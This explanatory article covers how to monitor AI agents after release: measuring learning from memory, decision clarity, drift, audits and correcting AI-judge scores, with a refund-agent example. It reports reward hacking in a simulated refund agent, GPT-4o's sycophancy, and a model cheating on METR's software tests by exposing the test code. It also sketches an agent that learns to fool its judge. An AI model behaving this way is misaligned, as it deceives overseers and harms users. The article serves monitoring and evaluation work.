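# What to measure after an AI agent is released: learning, clarity of decisions and drift

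## What can change in an AI agent after release

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, together with the software, instructions and memory around it. The tools may include a database, a web search, a payment system or a program that runs code. Companies use agents to write software, prepare insurance requests, answer customers and sort technical faults. Before release, developers test an agent on sample tasks and decide whether it works well enough. The results apply to the agent as it was when tested, but in the following months it may accumulate notes from its own work, the company that supplies the model may alter it, and customers may start to ask for different things. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system once it is at least partly in use. Monitoring an agent has to establish whether it still improves with experience,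 whether people can still tell what it decided and why, and whether its behaviour has changed.

### A refund agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the delivery record and the shop's refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a member of staff. The shop is the agent's operator. Another company, the provider, supplies the language model and sometimes part of the software around it.

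Every case leaves a trace, which is the stored record of one task's inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and any written reasoning. In the lamp case, the trace would hold the customer's message, the order lookup, the policy paragraph the agent retrieved, a few sentences of reasoning and the payment. Commercial monitoring products collect traces from live systems along with costs, response times and quality grades, according to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies take up AI. To find changes in the traces, the shop also needs a baseline, a record of how the agent behaved at a known earlier time, usually at release. Without a record that the agent approved 62 per cent of requests in its first month, the shop cannot tell later whether an approval rate of 71 per cent is unusual.

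Many of the agents that companies deployed in 2025 had similarly limited autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 deployed systems between April and November of that year. Of the surveyed agents, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 93 per cent served people rather than other software.

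### Learning by the agent itself

Some agents change because they learn from their own cases. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such an agent as a set of four parts, θ = (M, mem, T, W): the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which is the arrangement of steps around the model. After each task an update rule f turns the old parts into new ones:

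θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here τ is the trace of the task and r is the feedback on it, for instance a customer's rating.

Some deployed agents have no way to learn from the cases they handle. After ten thousand refunds, a shop's refund agent of this kind still has exactly the parts the shop installed, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is "still learning". The operator first has to ask whether the agent can learn, and how. It may carry text from earlier cases in its context, the material the model reads before it answers. It may write entries to a store and look up the relevant ones later. Or further training on earlier cases may change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Memory, in the broad sense, is whatever the agent keeps in any of these ways and can use in later tasks.

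*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a store of this kind, an open-source library called altk-evolve. After a task, a language model (generally the same one the agent runs on) reads the trace and writes one to three lessons, each a short instruction about what to do differently next time. The library groups lessons from similar tasks and merges those that give the same advice, because otherwise the store fills up with one-off remarks. On later tasks, the agent can request the relevant lessons. If staff overturned one of the refund agent's refusals, the model might write the lesson "look at the courier's photograph before refusing a damage claim", and the agent would retrieve it the next time a customer reported a broken lamp.

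Changing the weights is harder. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) gives two reasons to leave them alone. Retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and training on a small number of recent interactions erodes its general abilities. For 14 of the 20 agents from 2025 that Pan and colleagues studied, the team used an off-the-shelf model without tuning its weights. Five teams fine-tuned on examples, three of them only for some clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good results shape the weights. These figures do not show how many of the 20 agents kept notes from one case to the next, and tuning before release does not mean that an agent keeps learning afterwards.

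An agent that uses stored information is not necessarily learning. *ENGRAM* (2026), which sorts agents by whether their weights or their stored experience change, leaves out fixed collections of facts and scratchpads that serve a single task. For example, a refund agent does not learn by searching the shop's policy manual, because the searches do not change the manual. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) compares ExpeL, a design that gathers its experience offline, with Dynamic Cheatsheet, which revises its memory after each task while in use. An agent like ExpeL may have a full memory that stopped growing before release.

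An agent can learn even when its weights are fixed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent built on the model Mistral Large stored verdicts on its results, along with later corrections. Its success rate on a single trial was 2.6 times that of a version that could only consult a fixed collection of documents. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that in experiments on four benchmarks, retained experience reduced repeated exploration but could also make agents more likely to skip checks that the current task needed.

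Shao and colleagues produced a similar failure in a setting very close to the refund agent. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety held steady, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten queries per checkpoint in one simulated scenario are too few to show how often this would happen in a real shop. The researchers also tested seven models on 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, placing hand-written past experiences in each model's context. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose the action that had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without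 the memory, no model did so in any case. Because the histories were hand-written, the 60 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in live work, but the comparison does show that the memory caused the failures.

### Changes from outside the agent

A provider can alter an agent's behaviour without touching the model. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

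- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium.
- On March 26 it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent carried on without the record of why it had made its earlier choices.
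- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. One evaluation later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) pointed out that the model's weights stayed the same throughout. Each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's engineers could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and their internal tests did not reproduce the problem. An outside operator would have had less information. The changes affected the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but not its API, the interface through which other firms call the model from their own software. Two firms using the same model could therefore have seen quite different performance over the same period.

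Operators also change an agent when they edit its instructions, connect a new tool or move to a newer model. Pan and colleagues found that teams fit their prompts and tests so closely to one model's behavior that an upgrade can break a working agent. They also found that some teams keep the old model running beside the new one for this reason.

The incoming work can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the refund agent decides 95 per cent of simple requests correctly and 70 per cent of disputed ones. When 80 per cent of requests are simple, its overall score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent. Then the shop starts selling furniture, and half of all requests are disputed. The score falls to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5 per cent, although the agent's accuracy on each kind of request has not changed.

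The people who work with the agent also change, as do the customers who talk to it. New users of Claude Code let the agent act without approving its individual steps in about 20 per cent of sessions, and they grant it more autonomy as they gain experience, according to an Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If the shop's staff develop the same habit, they will correct fewer refunds in the sixth month than in the first, and the fall in corrections will look like improvement. Customers will report more broken glass once they learn that the agent pays promptly for it. Some users will stop using the agent. *Adoption Telemetry* points out that an agent can pass every benchmark while its intended users abandon it, and that monitoring tools then show only an unexplained fall in usage.

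An operator's view of these changes is partial, and differs from one source to the next.

| Source of change | What the shop can see | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own learning | New entries in a memory store, if the shop has access to it | Which entries alter decisions; what an update to the weights did |
| Provider or operator | Its own edits, if someone logs them; the model version and announced changes | Bugs, new defaults and instructions inside the provider's software |
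| Incoming work | The requests themselves, in the traces | A shift in the mix of cases, until someone sorts them by kind |
| People | Approvals, overrides, ratings, number of users | Why staff check less, or why customers word their claims differently |

When several of these change in the same month, the operator can seldom tell from the traces alone which change mattered, and has to replay old cases, changing one thing at a time.

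### Three questions that need separate answers

Learning efficacy is how much an agent's accumulated experience improves its later work, compared with the same agent without that experience. Decision clarity is how well a person can tell from the agent's record what it decided and why, and so predict or correct it. Drift is a change in the agent's behaviour or results over time that nobody intended or approved. The agent has drifted if it begins to accept 60-day returns because of a faulty lesson in its memory, but not if it does so because the shop extended its return period. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, but that figure comes from a simulation, not a deployed system.

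The refund agent could fail on learning, clarity or drift while doing well on the other two. For example, it may have stored 300 lessons without learning from them. It decides 88 per cent of cases correctly both with its memory and with the memory emptied, and a correction that a staff member makes on Monday does not prevent the same mistake on Friday. Its decisions still follow the same pattern as at release, and staff can easily read its reasons.

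Suppose a refund agent has become better at spotting false claims and its behaviour is otherwise stable. It records "outside the policy" as the reason for every refusal, but the deciding factor is how many refunds the customer has already had. Staff who read the record therefore cannot predict which customers the agent will refuse. When a customer complains, staff rewrite the policy text, even though it did not cause the refusal.

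An agent can drift even when its measured gain from learning stays the same. Suppose that at release the agent scores 84 per cent without its memory and 90 per cent with it, a gain of 6 points. The provider then changes a setting, and the scores fall to 77 and 83. The gain is still 6 points, and the agent's stated reasons still match its decisions, but seven more customers in every hundred now get the wrong answer. Customer ratings cannot replace separate measurements of learning, clarity and drift. In the simulation by Shao and colleagues, a high rating led the agent to start behaving wrongly.

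### Where monitoring practice stands

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compiled an inventory of what practitioners find difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and, at the largest, 157 participants from across the AI industry and research. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six categories of monitoring:

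- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Drift belongs under functionality, and decision clarity belongs mostly under human factors. Learning efficacy doesn't clearly fit any of the six categories, because none of their definitions mentions improvement through experience.

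The practitioners worried less about what to measure for functionality than about how to measure it. One participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Others wanted thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review, or a way to tell when a model has gone stale. They also lacked ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which to score a piece of work, which often arrives late, costs too much or never comes. The shop, for example, may never learn whether the lamp was broken on arrival. Pan and colleagues found the same problem with an insurance agent, whose developers learned of its mistakes only through later financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Of the 20 teams they studied, 15 evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, a fixed collection of tasks with expected answers. In their survey, 26 per cent of teams reported having no meaningful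 baseline, though "baseline" there meant an alternative to the agent, such as existing software or human staff, rather than the agent's own earlier behaviour.

Participants had a wider range of complaints about human factors than about any other subject, including scarce research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time and little understanding of what users intend. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning the way people change their behaviour through using a system. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues say "could signal" that the subject is relatively underexplored. The evidence is thin because it compares a count of remarks from unrecorded meetings with papers published no later than June 2025. Participants also pointed out that people tend to ignore automatic feedback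 surveys unless they are unhappy. The refund agent's survey would therefore mostly collect the views of customers whom the agent had refused, whether or not it was right to refuse them.

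## Scoring an agent's work when the right answer is not known

A score is a judgment of whether a particular piece of work was right. The shop needs scores to tell whether the refund agent has learned from its cases, whether its results have drifted, or whether a correction by staff has worked.

The shop can detect some changes without a score. It can find a rise in the approval rate, for example, by counting approvals. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, points out that a shift in a system's outputs alone does not show that its performance has fallen. The extra approvals could be mistakes, or they could be correct because the courier broke more lamps.

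Once an agent is released, the right answer to a case is seldom known in time to be useful, and working it out usually takes too much staff time. A staff member who needs ten minutes to reconstruct a case can get through about 50 in a working day.

The shop also learns the outcome of only some decisions. Suppose the agent refuses 300 requests in a month and 45 of the refusals are wrong. If one in three of the wrongly refused customers complains, and staff uphold every complaint, the shop counts 15 errors, an error rate of 5 per cent among refusals when the true rate is 15 per cent. Wrong approvals are even harder to detect, because customers don't complain when they receive money they shouldn't have. If the agent drifted towards approving everything, the error count would fall each month.

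Sometimes the decision changes the outcome. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) raises this problem for hospitals, where an AI system's recommendation may alter what happens to the patient. In the shop, if the agent asks a customer for a photograph, the customer might drop the claim, which leaves no outcome to score.

### What each kind of score measures

The strongest evidence is a verified end state, where a program checks whether the task left the right data behind. For the refund agent, the program can confirm that £40 reached the correct card and that the order is marked "refunded", but not that the customer deserved the refund. The end state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. A refund agent could open another customer's file before paying the right amount, and the check would still pass. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer,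 scores individual steps for this reason.

Such checks can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared the official rule-based checks of several web-agent benchmarks with experts' verdicts. The checks passed only 55.9 per cent of the runs that the experts considered successful. One check required the exact words "Acadia National Park" and failed an answer because of an inconsequential difference.

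The shop can collect reversals and reopened cases from its ordinary work without extra effort. A reversal is fairly good evidence that the agent made a mistake, although staff sometimes give in to an angry customer whom the agent had rightly refused. The absence of a reversal is weak evidence that the agent was right. Recent decisions also look better than older ones because customers have had less time to contest them. In September, for example, customers have had eight months to contest a refusal from January but only a few days to contest one from last week. The shop can avoid this error by counting only the reversals that come within, say, 30 days of each decision.

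Staff edits arrive sooner. If a staff member rewrites half of a reply the agent drafted, something was probably wrong with the draft. But people also edit for tone, and a low edit rate, like a high approval rate, may only mean that staff check less than they used to.

User ratings measure whether the customer was pleased, so an agent can raise its ratings by paying too readily. Unhappy customers are also the most likely to answer a survey.

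Another substitute for the right answer is a document that somebody wrote for a different purpose. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system by Coombs and colleagues for monitoring AI that reads medical images. A language model extracts a diagnosis from the radiologist's report, and the system compares it with the imaging model's prediction. Hospital administrators then inspect the disagreements. The shop could do the same with the warehouse's notes on returned lamps. According to the review, the extraction step also makes mistakes, and somebody has to measure those too.

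### The random audit

In a random audit, the shop picks decisions at random from all those the agent made in a period, and a person who knows the policy reviews each one. Neither the customer's temper nor the agent's confidence affects which decisions are picked, so the share of correct decisions in the audit is an unbiased estimate of the share in all the agent's work, to the extent that the auditors' verdicts are right.

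An audit also shows how biased the other scores are. For every audited case, the shop can look up whether the customer complained, how staff edited the reply and what rating the customer gave. If auditors find that 15 per cent of refusals were wrong but complaints identified only 5 per cent, the shop knows that complaints catch about one mistake in three. It has to repeat the audit next quarter to check whether that still holds. Without an audit, the shop can't tell whether complaints fell because decisions improved or because customers gave up complaining.

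The main drawback is the small sample. If auditors find 77 per cent of 200 decisions correct, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 200), or about 5.8 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Auditors can find problems sooner by checking the cases most likely to be wrong. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) discusses ways of choosing cases for labelling where a model's predictions are most uncertain, since models often perform badly there. However, a plain average over such cases makes the agent look worse than it is. The shop can still favour some cases if it records each case's chance of being selected and weights the results accordingly. Suppose it audits 100 approvals and 100 refusals, and finds 92 of the approvals and 80 of the refusals correct. The plain average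 is 86 per cent. If 70 per cent of all decisions are approvals, the right estimate is 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 80 = 88.4 per cent.

Auditors disagree with each other, too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs of smartphone agents as successes or failures. Any two annotators of the same run agreed 88.4 per cent of the time on average, and they settled the rest by discussion. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people produce the labels that AI research treats as truth, argues that all such labels could have come out differently under other choices. For the shop, a written rule on borderline cases matters as much as the number of auditors. If the rule changes in June, scores from before and after are not comparable.

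*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) shows how to set up an audit that tests an AI judge. Three experts independently labelled the same 100 runs, drawn at random from five agent configurations, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had exactly the same information as the judge, so disagreements could not come from a document that only one side had read.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model used to score another system's work. It can read every trace the refund agent produces, which no team of auditors could do. Published results on its accuracy vary widely, partly because the tasks differ.

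Judges do well on narrow questions with written criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents respect their user's preferences, a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7 per cent of individual criteria over 100 runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judges grading notes for each task and found kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 on subgoals.

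Verdicts on whole runs are less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried six judging methods with five language models, and accuracy ranged from 76 to 91 per cent. The simplest method, which showed the model the instruction and a sample of screenshots, did at least as well as the more elaborate ones. In *AgentRewardBench*, no judge exceeded 70 per cent precision, so at least 30 per cent of the runs each judge passed had failed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that newer language models, tested on part of the same data, reached 77 to 89 per cent precision but recognised only 35 to 65 per cent of the successful runs.

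These errors distort the reported pass rate. Of the 292 runs in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, 32 per cent were successful. The most lenient judge, a small model called Kev-4B, identified 88 per cent of the successes with a precision of 65.3 per cent. An operator who trusted it would have reported a pass rate of 0.88 × 32 / 0.653, or about 43 per cent. A judge that identified half of the successes with 80 per cent precision would have given the same agents a pass rate of 20 per cent.

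Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient depends on the model it uses. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs. In 30 of them the judge marked a successful run as failed, often because it used only the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, and in 71 the judge marked a failed run as successful. It would overlook a condition in the task, such as the word "nearest" in a request for a parking lot. If the shop replaced one of these models with the other, the agent's score would change without any change in the agent.

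### Correcting the judge's pass rate

An operator who knows how often the judge errs in each direction can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of correct decisions that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of wrong decisions that it fails. The share that the judge passes overall is then made up of correct decisions it recognised and wrong ones it missed:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

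Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge passes 74 per cent of the refund agent's decisions, and an audit found that the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.80. The true pass rate is (0.74 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.70, or 77 per cent.

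Now suppose the specificity has slipped to 0.70 without anyone noticing. The same 74 per cent now corrects to (0.74 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.60, or 73 per cent, but the shop still reports 77. A slip can also make the agent seem to improve. If the agent stays at 77 per cent, the weaker judge passes 76 per cent of its decisions instead of 74, and the shop applies the old correction and reports 80 per cent.

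Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out the error bars. The uncertainty has three parts: the number n of decisions that the judge scored, the number m₀ of wrong decisions in the audit, which fixes the specificity, and the number m₁ of correct ones, which fixes the sensitivity. Writing p for the observed pass rate, θ for the true one, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

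[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In simulations with 1,000 judged and 200 audited answers, 95 per cent intervals built this way contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true pass rate.

For the shop, using the formula to correct the judge's scores can give a less precise estimate than the audit alone. Suppose the judge scores 5,000 decisions, and auditors check 200 of them at random and find 154 correct. The corrected pass rate has a margin of about 6.7 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the 200 audited decisions on their own. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, where none of the seven judges they tested would have done better than using the human labels alone. On AlpacaEval,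 an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did do better than the human labels alone.

A method called PPI++ makes better use of a mediocre judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives it as

estimate = audit pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on all cases − judge's pass rate on the audited cases)

If the judge passed 72 per cent of the auditors' sample but 74 per cent of all decisions, the sample was probably a little harder than average. The correction multiplies this 2-point difference by λ and adds it to the auditors' pass rate. With a pass rate of 76 per cent and λ at 0.64, roughly the best value for this judge, the estimate is 77.3 per cent. For a useless judge λ falls to zero, so the estimate is the auditors' pass rate.

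| Method, with a true pass rate of 77 per cent | Approximate 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|
| 200 audited decisions, no judge | ±5.8 points |
| Judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 on 5,000 decisions, corrected by the formula | ±6.7 points |
| The same judge and audit, combined by PPI++ | ±4.4 points |
| Judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, corrected by the formula | ±3.6 points |

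All the margins depend on the judge having the same error rates in the audit as in the rest of the work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. It reports a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 for GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of review comments, and applies the correction to 65,704 pairs. The paper lists the assumption that these two figures stay constant as a limitation.

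Fiedler shows how badly a correction can fail when it assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model. He compared two language models on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge had been far worse at spotting Gemma's mistakes than Qwen's, and the correction enlarged the discrepancy because it divided by a small number. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

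The versions of an agent before and after an update are a similar pair. The new version may write longer or more confident explanations, and a judge that caught the old version's mistakes may miss the new one's. The judge's errors largely cancel in a before-and-after comparison only if its error rates are the same for both versions. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model compared, with their own intervals, and drawing a weaker conclusion when they are low or differ between models.

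Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan-Gladen formula because it stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the audited sample and the work being scored. Fiedler prefers PPI++ with fresh labels for each model because the judge's error rates change from model to model. If the shop audits a new random sample of each month's work, it does not have to assume that either the pass rate or the judge's error rates stay constant. Fresh labels are expensive, but an audit from release day cannot capture later changes in either.

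### When the agent learns from its own score

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle to monitoring. According to the law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A judge's pass rate may track the quality of the refund agent's work quite well while the judge's verdicts have no effect on the agent. Once the agent learns from those verdicts, it picks up whatever earns a pass, including mistakes the judge misses.

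Suppose the agent makes 500 decisions a month, of which 100 are wrong. The judge passes 90 per cent of the correct ones. It also passes 20 of the wrong ones, because the agent's explanation quotes a policy paragraph that sounds relevant. The pass rate is therefore 380 out of 500, or 76 per cent. The agent stores lessons from the cases that passed, including a lesson to quote a policy paragraph every time. Three months later it still makes 100 wrong decisions, but the judge now passes 60 of them, which raises the pass rate by eight points to 84 per cent. Correcting the pass rate with the judge's old specificity (the share of wrong decisions it rejects) would not help, because the agent's learning has lowered that specificity from 0.80 to 0.40.

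OpenAI made a mistake of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people used through ChatGPT. The new version, which it began releasing on 24 April 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

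Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. The results were good, as expected for a model trained to please users. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full return to the earlier version the next day.

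This account is OpenAI's own, and the company called its explanation an early assessment, saying that several changes may have contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The update also came from OpenAI's training, not from an agent's memory. But the warning came from testers, whose opinions were not part of the reward.

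To measure the effect of imperfect rewards, Wang and colleagues trained one small phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward, and then scored the results with a ground-truth checker. On the easier tasks, the agent's best success rate was 45.4 per cent with GPT-5-mini as the judge. It was 42.6 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 39.9 per cent with Qwen, both of which judged these tasks less accurately. A rule-based check led to 54.6 per cent, but the same check probably did the final scoring, which would make that figure somewhat too favourable. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate overall, but Qwen marked more failed attempts as successes, which may explain its lower result. The researchers call this only suggestive, because the agents trained with these two judges tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

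Some verdicts must therefore never reach the shop's agent. Auditors should still pass on mistakes they find, but they can divide each month's audit at random and use one half for lessons and the other for scoring. The shop must keep the scoring half out of the agent's memory and out of the examples used to improve the agent's instructions.

An agent may find the answers to a test even if they are left out of its memory. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass. In another task, it extracted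 source code describing the expected answer.

METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them left several of the longest and most informative tasks with no data, so the estimate was 71 hours with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

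The same runs gave results that differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on the scoring rule. The shop will face smaller versions of this choice, for example when the agent reaches the right refund by opening a file it had no permission to read. If the shop decides whether that counts as a pass after seeing the results, it can raise or lower the agent's score as it likes. It has to write the rule down beforehand and apply it to both old and new scores.

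## Testing whether experience makes the agent better

Suppose auditors find that the refund agent decided 58 per cent of disputed requests correctly in its first month and 68 per cent three months later. The agent stored several hundred lessons in between, but the improvement alone does not show that it learned from its cases. The provider may have moved it to a better model in the second month, or customers may have started to send clearer photographs. Either change would also raise the success rate of an agent that remembers nothing.

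Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had language models play the card game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only because they played better from the start. Epoch saw no evidence that the newer models were better at learning from one game to the next. Snorkel AI, a company that helped build one of the benchmarks described below, objects to ranking models by total score because a strong model that learns nothing can beat a weaker one that improves with practice.

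### Comparing the agent with a reset run

To find out what the memory contributes, the shop runs the agent under two conditions. In one, the agent has everything it has accumulated since release. In the other, the reset run, it has none of it. The model version, the instructions, the tools and the policy manual are the same in both. How the shop removes the memory depends on where the agent keeps it: it can disconnect a store of lessons, start with an empty context, or go back to the weights the agent had at release. The gain is the difference between the two scores:

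gain = score with memory − score in the reset run

If the reset run scores 60 per cent in the third month, the gain is 68 − 60 = 8 points. The agent had no memory at release, so its 58 per cent in the first month was in effect a reset score too. Chance aside, the remaining 2 points of improvement came from changes in the model, the instructions or the requests.

A gain of 8 points means more when there is little left to improve. Normalised gain therefore divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

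normalised gain = (score with memory − reset score) / (maximum score − reset score)

Suppose the agent can't get the information it needs to decide 5 per cent of disputes correctly, so the maximum is 95 per cent. The normalised gain is then (68 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 8/35, or 23 per cent. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare tasks with different scoring scales, and traces it to Richard Hake's 1998 survey of physics courses.

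The shop could use normalised gain to compare kinds of request. If memory raises the score on simple requests from 88 to 90 per cent, the gain is only 2 points, but the normalised gain is 2/7, or 29 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for disputes. A one-point difference in a score can change this figure considerably. If the reset run had scored 89, the normalised gain would be 17 per cent. The result also depends on a maximum that the shop has to estimate. If the true maximum for disputes is 85 per cent, the 8-point gain is a normalised gain of 32 per cent, not 23. The shop should therefore report both raw scores and the assumed maximum alongside the normalised gain.

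### How many cases the test needs

A difference between 60 and 68 per cent could easily arise by chance in a small sample. Statisticians call each group of cases in such a comparison an arm. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent limit on the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.60 and 0.68, n = 7.84 × 0.4576 / 0.0064, or about 560 cases per arm. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number, so a 4-point gain, from 60 to 64 per cent, requires about 2,300 per arm.

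One auditor who reviews 50 cases a day would need more than four working weeks to score the 1,120 cases. An AI judge is faster, but its errors make the two arms look more alike. A judge that passes 90 per cent of correct decisions and fails 80 per cent of wrong ones would pass 67.6 per cent of one arm and 62 per cent of the other. The gap would shrink from 8 points to 5.6, so the test would need about 1,140 cases per arm. Even then, the comparison is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in both arms.

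The shop needs fewer cases if it runs each one both with and without memory, because a hard case is then hard for both arms. Suppose that, out of every 100 cases, memory turns 14 wrong decisions into right ones and 6 right decisions into wrong ones. The gain is still 8 points, but about 240 cases, each run twice, are enough to detect it. Only the 20 in every 100 cases where the two runs differ affect the estimate. Some of these will differ by chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same request.

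### Running the test in production

The simplest live test randomly assigns incoming requests to the agent with or without its memory. The code-hosting company GitHub did this with its programming assistant Copilot, which keeps notes about each project's code. Developers merged 90 per cent of the pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that Copilot made with memories and 83 per cent of those it made without them, according to Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview*. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews rose by 2 per cent. GitHub reported p-values below 0.00001 for both results, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures come from ordinary work on real projects, but they are GitHub's own, and a merge shows that a developer accepted the change, not that it was correct.

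The shop should assign customers rather than individual requests, so that someone who reports two broken lamps doesn't have one claim decided with memory and the other without. It also has to check for memory that several agents share. In *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview*, GitHub (2026) explains that notes from the coding agent can help Copilot's code reviews, so a reset run of the code reviewer would have to exclude those notes.

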